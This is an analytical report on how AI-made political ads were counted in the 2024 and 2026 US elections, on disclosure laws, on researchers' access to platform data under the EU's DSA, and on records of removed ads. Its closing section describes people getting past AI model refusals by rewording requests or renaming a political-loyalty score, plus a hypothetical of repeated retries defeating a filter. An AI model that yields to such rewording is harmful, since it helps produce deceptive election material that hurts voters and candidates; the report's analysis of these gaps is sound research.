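Neither Meta's library nor the broadcast political files has a field for AI use, so anyone counting AI-made political ads nationally has to find them first. Two university teams have tried to do this, one during the 2024 election and the other during the 2026 midterms.

### Seventy-one examples

In July 2024, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) opened a public collection called the AI Political Archive. Its partners were a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina and the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024) describes a plan to record harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes, especially in the state and local races that get little press attention. Consultants would submit examples of their own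 work, and the researchers would check and classify them.

Consultants sent in very few examples. According to CSMaP's *When It Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* (2025), research assistants collected most of the archive's 71 examples. The researchers suspect that consultants did not want to admit using AI because voters dislike it. An October 2026 poll makes that plausible. In it, 84% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate even its own candidate's voice with AI, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

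Many of the 71 examples had already made national news, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. Others came from less prominent campaigns. One congressional candidate used AI to add different scenes to a video ad, a candidate for governor published deceptively altered images, and somebody reportedly drafted a voter pamphlet with a language model. The total includes phone calls, social media posts and a pamphlet as well as ads, so it is not a count of AI-made ads.

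The assistants went through the political ads in Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They also tried to export the ads and search them by keyword, but the exported data did not include the notice, even though the platforms displayed it on screen.

Other teams had similar trouble. *Wired*, *Rest of World* and the German Marshall Fund each collected fewer than 100 examples. Researchers at Purdue University collected just under 500, but they included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017. Purdue's database is therefore better for studying how people use AI to talk about politics, but its larger size doesn't mean that campaigns used AI seven times as often as the New York team thought. None of these collections could show what share of political ads used AI, because nobody had checked the rest of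 the ads.

The low numbers nevertheless influenced how people remember the election. In *‘Not the AI election’*, Tuquero (2024) set out to explain why AI had not defined the campaign. CSMaP's researchers also saw little sign that campaigns had used AI widely to deceive voters, but they argued that 71 examples were too few to settle the matter. Their caution seems right, since the search depended largely on campaigns' own notices.

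### What one column would have changed

CSMaP proposes adding a yes-or-no field to the downloadable data to show whether a political ad used synthetic content. With this field, researchers could have filtered a spreadsheet for "yes" and found every declared ad in a few minutes, without help from consultants. They would also have had each ad's payer, dates, and spending and impression ranges. They could then have compared the declared ads with the rest to calculate what share of a state's or party's ads were declared as using AI.

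The field would still have relied on advertisers to declare their own use of AI. A "no" would have meant only that the advertiser had not declared any, so the count would have been a minimum. But a complete list of declared ads is useful even if the declarations are unreliable, because investigators who find an AI-made ad by other means can check whether it is on the list. By checking enough ads, they can estimate how often advertisers fail to declare.

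A single yes-or-no answer also groups very different ads together. A campaign video can use AI simply to replace stock footage of a handshake. Rogelberg describes an ad by Ken Paxton that used it to create a fake version of his opponent, the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Someone studying deception would have to watch the ads marked "yes" to separate the two kinds, though that is far less work than watching every ad.

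Meta's library data still has no such field, and CSMaP found the same gap in Google's data in March 2025.

### The Wesleyan count

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, has tracked US election advertising for many years. In May 2026, it published its first count of ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The count covered broadcast television ads, ads streamed on television sets, and online ads.

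The group could count an ad if it carried a disclaimer about AI, or if a news outlet or AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, had identified it as AI-made. The group's coders also watched ads and flagged likely cases, which the research team then had to confirm. AdImpact estimated the spending on each ad, so the group did not depend on Meta's spending ranges and could include television, for which the public files hold no copies of the ads.

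The group updated its figures twice before the election. The table's counts of ads with and without a disclaimer are calculated from the group's published percentages.

| | Late May | Early September | 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made ads found | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | $19.7 million | Just under $80 million | $137 million |
| Ads with an AI disclaimer | 16 (48%) | 51 (31%) | 59 (27%) |
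| Ads without one | 17 | 113 | 161 |
| Share from Republican or conservative sponsors | 70% | 80% | 81% |

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) also reports that 69% of the ads in September had no disclaimer, and that these ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors had therefore spent an average of about $550,000 on each ad without a disclaimer and about $350,000 on each ad with one. A search for disclaimers alone would have found fewer than a third of the ads and less than a quarter of the spending.

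The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher still. The group finds some ads by searching for disclaimers, so it is more likely to count an ad that has one. Michael Franz, one of the group's directors, said in May that the group could catch obvious deepfakes, such as a video of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate in Maine on the back, but missed less obvious uses of AI.

Some of the disclaimers were also easy to overlook. In one ad, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed a fake Talarico reading aloud social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier. The Express Tribune (2026) says the words "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner in an "easy-to-miss font". Such a notice may satisfy a law, but viewers and research assistants could still miss it.

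### How much of the rise is real

The number of ads in the count grew more than sixfold between May and October. Better detection must explain some of this growth. In May, the coders had only just started checking ads for AI and had not caught up with those already on air, so some of the ads the group added over the summer had probably been running before May. By September, the coders were looking for AI-made visuals in general as well as deepfakes.

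The disclaimers give a rough way to separate better detection from a real increase. Coders need no special skill to recognise an ad that announces its use of AI, so their growing experience should have had less effect on the number of these ads. It rose from about 16 to about 59, which is nearly fourfold. If the ads without disclaimers had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 63 of them in October:

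17 × 59 / 16 ≈ 63

The group found 161. The other 98 or so could come from better detection, or from campaigns becoming less willing to disclose AI. This estimate also has weaknesses, since coders who watch more ads will notice more disclaimers, and new state laws may have led some campaigns to add them. But it suggests that the use of AI in ads grew several times over within five months, even if not sixfold.

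Other evidence points to a real increase. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 20 had first run since the beginning of April. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political consultants said they used AI tools at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Republicans also told Axios that AI-made ads were cheaper and easier to produce than traditional ones, which gave campaigns a practical motive to use them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

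Some of the sevenfold growth in spending on AI-made ads would have happened even if their share of all ad spending had stayed the same, because campaigns spend more on advertising as an election approaches. Total ad spending for the cycle rose from just under $2 billion in late May to more than $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

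| | AI-made ads | All ads | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $19.7 million | About $2 billion | About 1% |
| October | $137 million | About $7 billion | About 2% |

If the two totals cover the same kinds of races, the known share of AI-made ads only doubled, and some of that increase must come from better detection. The October share is slightly too low because the AI figure ends two weeks before the total. Either way, about 98% of the money went to ads nobody had identified as AI-made.

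The comparison with 2024 shows the largest difference but is also the least precise. Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in that election, but it described the May 2026 count as a new line of analysis, so it may have searched less thoroughly in 2024. A less thorough search can't explain most of the difference, however. Even if the group had found only 1% of the AI-made ads in 2024 by value, the true figure would have been under $5 million, less than 4% of the October 2026 total.

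### The figure after the election

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the post-election total, citing a Poynter story by Loreben Tuquero. It doesn't name the researchers behind the number, but it puts the total at more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024. That fits Wesleyan's figure of less than $50,000 for 2024, so the $187 million probably continues the same count. If it does, campaigns spent about $50 million of it, more than a quarter, in roughly the last three weeks before the election, unless the researchers also found older ads that they had missed.

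Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is hard to reconcile with the October count, in which about 42 of the 220 ads came from other sponsors. Those 42 would make up 10% of the total only if the researchers had added about 200 ads within a month, all of them Republican. They had added 56 between early September and 11 October. The 90% is more likely a share of spending, since Rogelberg reports that Republican sponsors already accounted for 88% of the money in October.

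The Republican lead seems real. In a survey Greenwood reports, Republican consultants were more likely than Democratic ones to say they used AI every day, and this result did not depend on anyone recognising AI in a video. Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, attributes the gap to Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI, which makes their voters more tolerant of AI-made ads.

The count captures little of the AI use that leaves no visible trace. Consultants in the same survey reported using AI routinely, and Greenwood lists drafting scripts, analysing data and writing fundraising emails among the common tasks. If a language model writes a script and an actor reads it to a camera, coders see no sign of AI. That would explain why 83% of consultants use AI every week but only about 2% of ad spending goes to ads that researchers recognise as AI-made. A law creating an AI field would therefore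 have to state whether an AI-written script counts.

### Laws that require a notice

Most American laws on AI in political ads apply to what viewers see. No federal law requires a disclaimer, but the states have moved quickly. Tuquero counted 16 states that had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2024. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* counted 26 with laws on political deepfakes in December 2025, and the law firm Wiley counted more than 30 in June 2026.

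Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) divides these laws into three types.

| Type of law | Examples | What an archive could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The ad must carry a disclaimer | New Mexico, Mississippi | Whether the ad shows a notice, if someone looks |
| Nobody may use AI to impersonate a person in order to deceive voters | Maryland, Texas | Nothing, unless a case reaches court |
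| People own their likeness and voice and can sue over imitations | Montana, Virginia | Nothing, unless a case reaches court |

Disclaimer laws are the most common. Colorado and Washington require a label in the file's metadata as well as on the screen. Because software can read metadata, these two laws come closest to providing the missing field. But a metadata label helps the public only if the platform keeps it when the advertiser uploads the ad and then copies it into the archive's data.

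New York's election law requires a notice on political communications that contain materially deceptive media. Since June 2026, commercial advertisers in the state have also had to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-made figures that look like human actors. Both notices appear in the ad itself, so a researcher would have to look for them the way the New York University assistants did.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is better suited to counting. It requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable format, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Even if every generator complies, the mark will be in the media file, and Article 39 of the DSA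 does not require platforms to look for it or report it in their ad archives.

### Missing notices and broken laws

AI-made attacks on rival candidates became fairly common over the summer of 2026. That September, Goldin (2026) concluded in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, written for the Associated Press, that state laws had not produced consistent disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads that carry no disclosure.

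Not all of the 69% of ads without a disclaimer in September broke the law. Some ran in states that require no notice. Texas bans deceptive impersonation, but The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a bill from the previous year that "would have required" disclosures in political ads using AI. Other ads may have used AI only for a background or a crowd, which a law on deepfakes would not cover. Most states also allow satire, and courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds because the laws did not exempt it.

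To calculate a rate of non-compliance, researchers would need to know where and when each ad ran, whether it realistically depicted a real person and whether an exemption applied. Wesleyan found AI-made ads in 34 states, and researchers would have to compare each ad with the law in force where and when it ran. An archive that recorded location, dates and AI use would supply most of these facts, but somebody would still have to watch the ads to judge whether they were satire.

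Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the ad. In most states with these laws, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue the ad's sponsor. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison. A candidate will probably hear about a deepfake on statewide television, but may never see one that a campaign shows online to a few thousand voters in another district. A searchable AI field would help the people these laws are meant to protect find those ads.

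### What a detector can add

Automated detection could find AI-made ads that advertisers don't declare. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake-detection software, scanned ad files and flagged 3,379 as AI-made, only two of which mentioned AI. If every flag were correct, advertisers would have disclosed AI in 0.06% of cases, compared with 27% in Wesleyan's October count.

The company benefits when undisclosed AI seems common. Even a good detector can also produce a misleading total when most ads are not AI-made. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 ads, of which 2,000 use AI. If it recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will count 3,760 AI-made ads, almost twice the true number.

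| | Number of ads | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Made without AI | 98,000 | 1,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,760 |

More than half of the flagged ads would have been made without AI. These ads would have no reason to mention AI, so each would look like a case of an advertiser hiding its use.

False positives could therefore greatly exaggerate the number of undisclosed ads in Resemble AI's scan, but they can't easily explain the low disclosure rate. If half of the 3,379 flags were wrong, the rate among the remaining files would still be only about 0.12%. To reach Wesleyan's 27%, only seven of the flags could have been correct. More likely, the two groups counted different things. Wesleyan looked for disclaimers in political ads and selected some of them because they had one, while an ordinary commercial ad may not need a disclaimer. The result also depends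 on whether a "mention" could be a notice in the picture or had to be machine-readable text.

A fair test of an AI detector would run it on ads whose makers have shown how they produced them, and would publish how many ads made without AI it flagged. Without such a test, an archive should record a detector's results separately from advertisers' declarations, so that users can count either without treating a detector's guess as the advertiser's own disclosure.

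## Researchers' access to platform data

Anyone who wants to know what an ad archive lacks has to start with ads from somewhere else. Suppose volunteers save 200 different ads from their screens and find 150 of them in an archive that lists 60,000. If the volunteers' ads are typical, about 80,000 ads ran and the archive lacks 20,000:

60,000 × 200 / 150 = 80,000

Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of those appear in a second catch. Nobody could have made this estimate from the 60,000 entries alone. A platform could compare its archive with its own sales records, but the public would have to trust the result. Someone other than the archive's keeper must therefore also be able to measure what the archive is missing.

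### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public search | Anyone can look up individual items | The platform chooses the search fields |
| Bulk download or API | Researchers can count and compare thousands of items | The data contains only what the platform supplies |
| Controlled access | Approved researchers can study data the public never sees | Approval is slow, and the platform still supplies the data |
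| Independent collection | Researchers can compare what people saw with what the platform recorded | Samples are small, and the platform's terms may forbid it |

Researchers can collect data independently by scraping, which means copying public pages with software, or by asking volunteers to install a browser extension or donate their data. Scraping, used in the 2022 audit of Facebook's library, can show when an entry changes or disappears, but researchers need volunteers to learn which ads a particular person received. Bouchaud could show that X's archive returned only 58% of a sample because the sample came from users' own feeds.

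### The Ad Observatory

In 2020, Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that also took part in the audit, released a browser extension called Ad Observer. About 16,000 people installed it. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed them and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices, and the team published the ads on a website called the Ad Observatory.

The extension addressed two gaps in the official library. At the time, the library did not list targeting criteria for US political ads, while the notices gave some of the characteristics an advertiser had chosen. Volunteers' copies also preserved undeclared political ads that were no longer in the library. Facebook could not have published a list of these ads itself, because it had not recognised them as political.

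In October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to shut down the extension. The team refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts. Laura Edelson, who led the project with Damon McCoy, said this also cut off their access to Ad Library data. A company that controls the official data can therefore deny it to researchers who collect their own.

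Facebook defended the suspensions on privacy grounds, saying the extension gathered information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. The concern was reasonable after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app had collected data on its users' friends. Facebook had agreed to stricter privacy controls in a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and it presented the suspensions as consistent with that settlement.

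But the people whose privacy Facebook meant were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their ads. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it, said the extension did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not forced it to act.

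Facebook also said it had offered the researchers other ways to get data. An official dataset could have filled the gap in targeting information, but it would not have included the ads Facebook had missed.

### The end of free access

Platforms then reduced official access to their data. Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*). CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is much more restrictive. According to NetLab UFRJ, approved researchers who use the library's API may analyse Facebook and Instagram data only inside a controlled environment and may not move structured data to their own computers. A separate web interface allows some downloads. These limits make results harder to check, since a second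 team needs its own approval to see the data.

Shortly after Twitter's free programme ended, Article 40(12) of the EU's DSA gave researchers a right to data that anyone can see on a very large platform. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for reading this right broadly, to cover everything a platform publicly displays. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections or fundamental rights.

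### What X offered researchers

*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025), which found X's ad archive unlawful, also found that X had broken Article 40(12). When the duty to give researchers access to data began on 28 August 2023, X offered them the same paid access as any business. A subscription with enough data for many projects cost $5,000 a month, and a larger one started at $42,000. The cheapest subscription that allowed downloads gave access to 10,000 posts a month, although users write several hundred million a day. More than a hundred projects stopped between April and November 2023, some of them EU-funded. Researchers who regained access later could not fully make up for the lost time, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

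X claimed that researchers could also have requested free access through a general email address in its help pages. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known about this. In November 2023 X introduced an application form, and it approved the first requests on 26 January 2024.

| | Twitter's free academic programme, until spring 2023 | X's free access under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
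| Posts per month | 10 million | 1 million |
| Duration | Indefinite or adapted to the project | 6 months |
| Researchers with access | Thousands | 12 by May 2024 |

If users write 300 million posts a day, the new quota covers about one post in 9,000. One researcher asked for access until September 2026, when the project was due to end, but received it only until June 2024.

Many applicants failed because X read the eligibility rules narrowly. The law says researchers must use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X rejected projects whose subject it considered too broad, while the Commission held that "solely" limits the purpose for which the data is used, not the scope of the project. One successful applicant had deliberately proposed a narrow study of election misinformation that X could hardly refuse, but X still asked three times for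 confirmation that the study would not cover misinformation in general.

X also turned down two applicants because they worked outside the EU, although the law contains no such restriction. One of them had answered several rounds of questions over four months before learning this. The application form asked about board members and indirect sources of funding. Two researchers feared that X was using the answers to map who paid for research in the field. X's lawsuits against several of its critics made this fear more plausible.

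Most rejected applicants received a standard email that named an unmet requirement without explaining the problem. The email came from an address they had used throughout the process, but a note now said that nobody monitored replies. X did not automatically send applicants a copy of their form, so some had to answer follow-up questions without seeing what they had written. Several researchers told the Commission they would not try again, and others never applied because colleagues had warned them.

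Researchers could not safely collect the data themselves either, because X's terms prohibited scraping for any purpose without its written consent. Ethics boards are reluctant to approve a project that breaks a platform's terms. The Commission considered scraping necessary for some research, including checks on the quality of the data that X provides through its API. Those checks require data collected independently of the API.

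### X's answer to the findings

X again argued mainly that it lacked guidance. It said its caution was lawful because the Commission had failed to adopt the detailed rules that Article 40 calls for. The Commission adopted rules in July 2025, but they set out the procedure for non-public data, which falls under a different paragraph. That makes it harder to argue that Article 40(12) could not work without them.

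X also said that public posts can reveal sensitive information, especially in large quantities, and that a hostile government could pose as a researcher to learn how to manipulate voters. The danger is real, but X was selling the same data to any customer who accepted its terms and paid $5,000 a month, which a hostile government could presumably afford more easily than a university department. X answered complaints about the cost by saying that researchers commonly receive grants to buy data.

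X's defence of the quota was better. One applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts a month, and X said that other platforms set lower limits. It also objected to the comparison with Twitter's old programme, arguing that companies have a reason not to be generous if regulators treat past generosity as the legal standard. This warning is sensible, but it has no bearing on the unexplained refusals. X also argued that it did not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, and that the DSA would have allowed such a ban.

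In the action plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X promised free access, faster screening of applications and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The new terms could matter most for archives, because they would let researchers check X's records without asking X for the data. However, X had rejected NetLab's October 2025 application for access that December, the month of the fine, without giving a further reason.

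X rejects about three quarters of researchers' applications for data access, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to conference notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns. Bruns mentions two sources for such figures, the platforms' own reports and a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, to which researchers submit their results. Such a tracker may attract people with complaints, as X pointed out about an earlier report, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between the two platforms.

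### Non-public data for approved researchers

Article 40(4) also gives researchers a right to data that the public cannot see. The examples Ohme and Seiling give are logs of what users saw, moderation records and measurements of recommendation systems. With such data, researchers could answer questions that the monitors in Hungary had to leave open, including when Meta recognised an ad as political.

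Researchers apply to a national regulator rather than to the platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Researcher survey report* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Applicants must belong to a research institution, though it can be outside the EU, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes and enter mediation. Matheson, an Irish law firm, says a platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may need to appeal at this stage.

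The system opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application for TikTok data that a team filed with the Dutch regulator that day. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days, and found against the team on five of seven points. It said the team had not proved that it qualified as vetted researchers, and had not provided enough information about its independence from commercial interests or enough evidence of its data security. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot that covered the procedure in detail, so less experienced applicants will probably find it at least as hard.

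Researchers have applied for data less often than regulators expected. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that 103 researchers in the Irish regulator's survey planned to make 602 requests in the first year. The European Commission counted 49 applications to all the national regulators by 19 May 2026. At that rate, researchers would make about 88 in a year, or 15% of the number planned. Some of the 49 concern advertising transparency and AI features.

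No request for vetted access appears to have succeeded. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026), a mid-September summary of a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reports that regulators still had not approved any requests. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch wrote only that it had filed a request, although an analysis of ChatGPT's new legal status, published 12 days before Bruns's summary, described the group as already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries.

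Even a successful applicant would receive data that the platform had selected and prepared. Bruns reports that Weller, in a lecture, recommended combining DSA access with scraping and data donated by users. Ads donated by users can show that entries are missing from an archive, and the platform's internal records may then explain why.

### Whether these rights extend to chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply. Researchers should therefore be able to request public and non-public data about the service from January 2027. OpenAI will also have to publish an ad archive because it is introducing ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

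The classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people use the chatbot without necessarily searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it remains to be seen whether the chat function will be covered in its own right. They suggest that it could count as a "related system", which OpenAI must include in its risk assessment of the service. If so, vetted researchers could ask for data about the chat function.

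The right to access public data probably won't help researchers much in studying persuasion in chats, because a platform doesn't normally show one user's conversation to others. Researchers would have to rely on the slower Article 40(4) process or on volunteers who donate their conversations, which raises greater privacy problems than copying ads.

### How 15 platforms compare

NetLab's 2026 index, based on tests from 2025, shows how much access depends on the country. NetLab scored 15 platforms from 0 to 100 in Brazil, the EU and the UK, with separate scores for users' public posts and for ads. The criteria included how easily researchers could get the data and whether it was complete, consistent and up to date. A score of 0 means "not available", and higher scores fall into five 20-point bands: negligible, minimal, deficient, limited and meaningful.

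| | Ads, Brazil | Ads, EU | Ads, UK | Users' public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Deficient | Limited | Meaningful | Negligible |
| YouTube | Negligible | Limited | Deficient | Meaningful |
| TikTok | Not available | Limited | Limited | Deficient in the EU and UK; no research API in Brazil |
| X | Not available | Negligible | Not available | Limited |

Only YouTube and Bluesky reached the top band for access to users' posts, and ten of the 15 platforms were rated deficient or worse everywhere. For ads, seven of the 14 platforms that sell them were rated negligible or worse in all three places. X's archive returned no data for any search the researchers tried, and X had not answered their request to use its ad API after three months.

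Some of the rankings should be interpreted carefully. Meta scores higher in the UK than in the EU because the index gives a lot of weight to data downloads. Meta's website allows these only for political ads, which Meta no longer accepts in the EU. But no British law requires the features Meta offers in the UK, so the company could withdraw them.

X's relatively good score for posts is also surprising, given that it refused NetLab free access. The score presumably reflects the paid access X sells, which cost from $200 to $5,000 a month in 2025. Facebook and Instagram scored lower because Meta bans researchers from taking data out of its controlled environment, even though it had approved NetLab's application. A researcher with no budget might well learn more from Meta than from X.

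Differences between countries are easier to interpret because the same company runs the same kind of service in each. TikTok's ad library includes ads shown in Europe but none shown in Brazil. Google stopped accepting political ads in Brazil in 2024, and the public can no longer download current ad data there. Meta lets Brazilian researchers download only ads it has labelled as political or about social issues. To find political ads that Meta has failed to label, they would have to scrape the library while the ads were still running, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension, as Silva and colleagues did in 2018.

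## Records of rejected ads, refused requests and banned campaigns

Volunteers can use a browser extension to save the ads they see, but not messages that a model refused to write or a platform blocked. Usually only those who rejected such a message and those who wanted it have a record of it.

The word "rejected" can refer to five different events, and a single campaign can go through all of them. Suppose a campaign asks a chatbot for a video of an opponent admitting to taking bribes, and the chatbot refuses. The campaign rewords its request, gets several versions and discards all but one. A platform blocks the resulting ad before it runs. A slightly altered copy gets past the check and runs for two days before the platform removes it. The platform then bans the campaign's account.

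| Event | Who has a record | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses a request | The AI developer and the user | Occasional totals and examples |
| A campaigner discards a draft | The campaigner, and the developer if its service wrote the draft | Nothing |
| A platform blocks an ad before it runs | The platform and the advertiser | Nothing in the ad archive |
| A platform removes an ad that has run | The platform and the advertiser | In the EU, a reduced archive entry; elsewhere, whatever the platform decides to keep |
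| A platform or developer bans an account | The company and the account holder | Totals and selected cases |

Article 39 of the DSA applies only to ads that a platform has shown to users, so refused requests, discarded drafts and blocked ads do not appear in European ad archives. US broadcasters have a wider duty, since they must also record refused requests for airtime in their political files.

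Even the AI developer has no record of refused requests when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models. Commercial AI companies' records therefore leave out some of the people with the most to hide, and stricter logging could push more of them towards local models.

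### Removed ads under Article 39(3)

Under Article 39(3) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), when a platform removes an ad as allegedly illegal or against its own rules, the archive entry must leave out the ad's content, the person or organisation behind it and the payer. The platform must instead explain what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated systems, and which law or rule the ad broke. If an authority ordered the removal, the entry cites the legal basis of the order instead. The dates, the targeting criteria and the number of people reached stay in the archive.

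Legislators presumably did not want a public archive to keep distributing illegal material. But the paragraph treats ads that break a platform's own rules the same way. The archive therefore omits the content and payer of an ordinary campaign ad on a platform that bans political advertising, just as it does for a fraudulent deepfake.

Leaving out the payer's name is the hardest part to justify. Naming a payer doesn't spread a harmful message, and investigators need the name to connect a removed ad with later ones from the same source. The best reason for leaving it out is that platforms make mistakes, and naming the payer would publicly accuse someone of breaking the law based on a private company's judgment. I worry about this more when the platform believes an ad is a crime than when the ad only broke the platform's own rules.

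Meta shows more about removed ads than Article 39(3) requires. Its library kept the removed ads in Hungary, so monitors could count how many times a page relaunched the same five videos. Under a literal reading of the provision, entries for removed ads "shall not include" the content and the names, so a platform that followed it strictly would have left the monitors with much less information. A full explanation of each removal would also have helped them by showing whether Meta had removed an ad or it had expired.

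Ads disappeared from Google's archive once Google terminated them, although the DSA still requires an entry with the reason for the removal. Even a correct entry would be hard to find, because users can search Google's archive only by advertiser or web address, and the entry would no longer name the advertiser.

### A public database without the content

Article 24(5) of the DSA also requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to the European Commission, which has published them in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database "revolutionary" compared with transparency reports and audits, because earlier sources mostly contained totals for six months or more and little information about individual decisions.

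Each statement of reasons describes the type of content, the restriction, whether the platform used automated systems, and whether it relied on the law or its own terms. The statement does not include the content, and platforms must remove personal data from it before submitting it. A removed ad can therefore leave two public records in the EU, an archive entry and a statement of reasons, neither of which shows the ad.

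*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Nobody can read that many, so researchers depend on the categories that platforms choose.

Readers can learn very little from some of those categories. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), which analysed 156 million statements from two months, found that one of the main reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the scope of their service, which means only that the platform did not want it. Platforms seldom gave misinformation as the reason, but they may have removed it more often under other categories. A deepfake of a candidate could be filed under misinformation, harm to elections, fraud or the catch-all category, depending on who filled in the form.

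The same analysis found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may have been much stricter, or the two companies may have counted differently. X also reported that it made every decision without automation. The audit of 353 million statements compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a considerable share of the data inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

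*Automated Transparency*, based on 131 million statements from November 2023, partly blames the database's design, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion. These audits date from the database's first few months, and platforms may report more carefully now. But even with better reporting, a researcher could not judge whether a removal was right without seeing what the platform removed.

### What 250,000 refusals cannot show

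AI developers have published far less about refusals. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before that year's US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

OpenAI's figure of 250,000 refusals includes more than attempted deepfakes, because ChatGPT had instructions to refuse images of real people whatever their purpose. A request for Harris on a birthday card counted the same as a request for a fake photograph of her arrest. OpenAI also did not publish how many requests got through, how many people made the 250,000 requests, or how often the model refused something harmless.

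Two invented developers show why this matters. Both announce 250,000 refusals.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Deceptive requests refused | 225,000 | 50,000 |
| Deceptive requests fulfilled | 25,000 | 450,000 |
| Share of deceptive requests refused | 90% | 10% |

Developer A appears to have a good filter and Developer B a poor one, although their announcements would be identical. Even A's 90% refusal rate could be misleading if people tried more than once. Suppose its deceptive requests came from 25,000 people, each of whom was refused nine times and succeeded on the tenth attempt. This would produce the 225,000 refusals and 25,000 successes in the table, even though everyone eventually got what they requested.

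Some people reword their requests when an AI model refuses or questions them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial operation in Malaysia. When the company's model, Claude, refused requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring.

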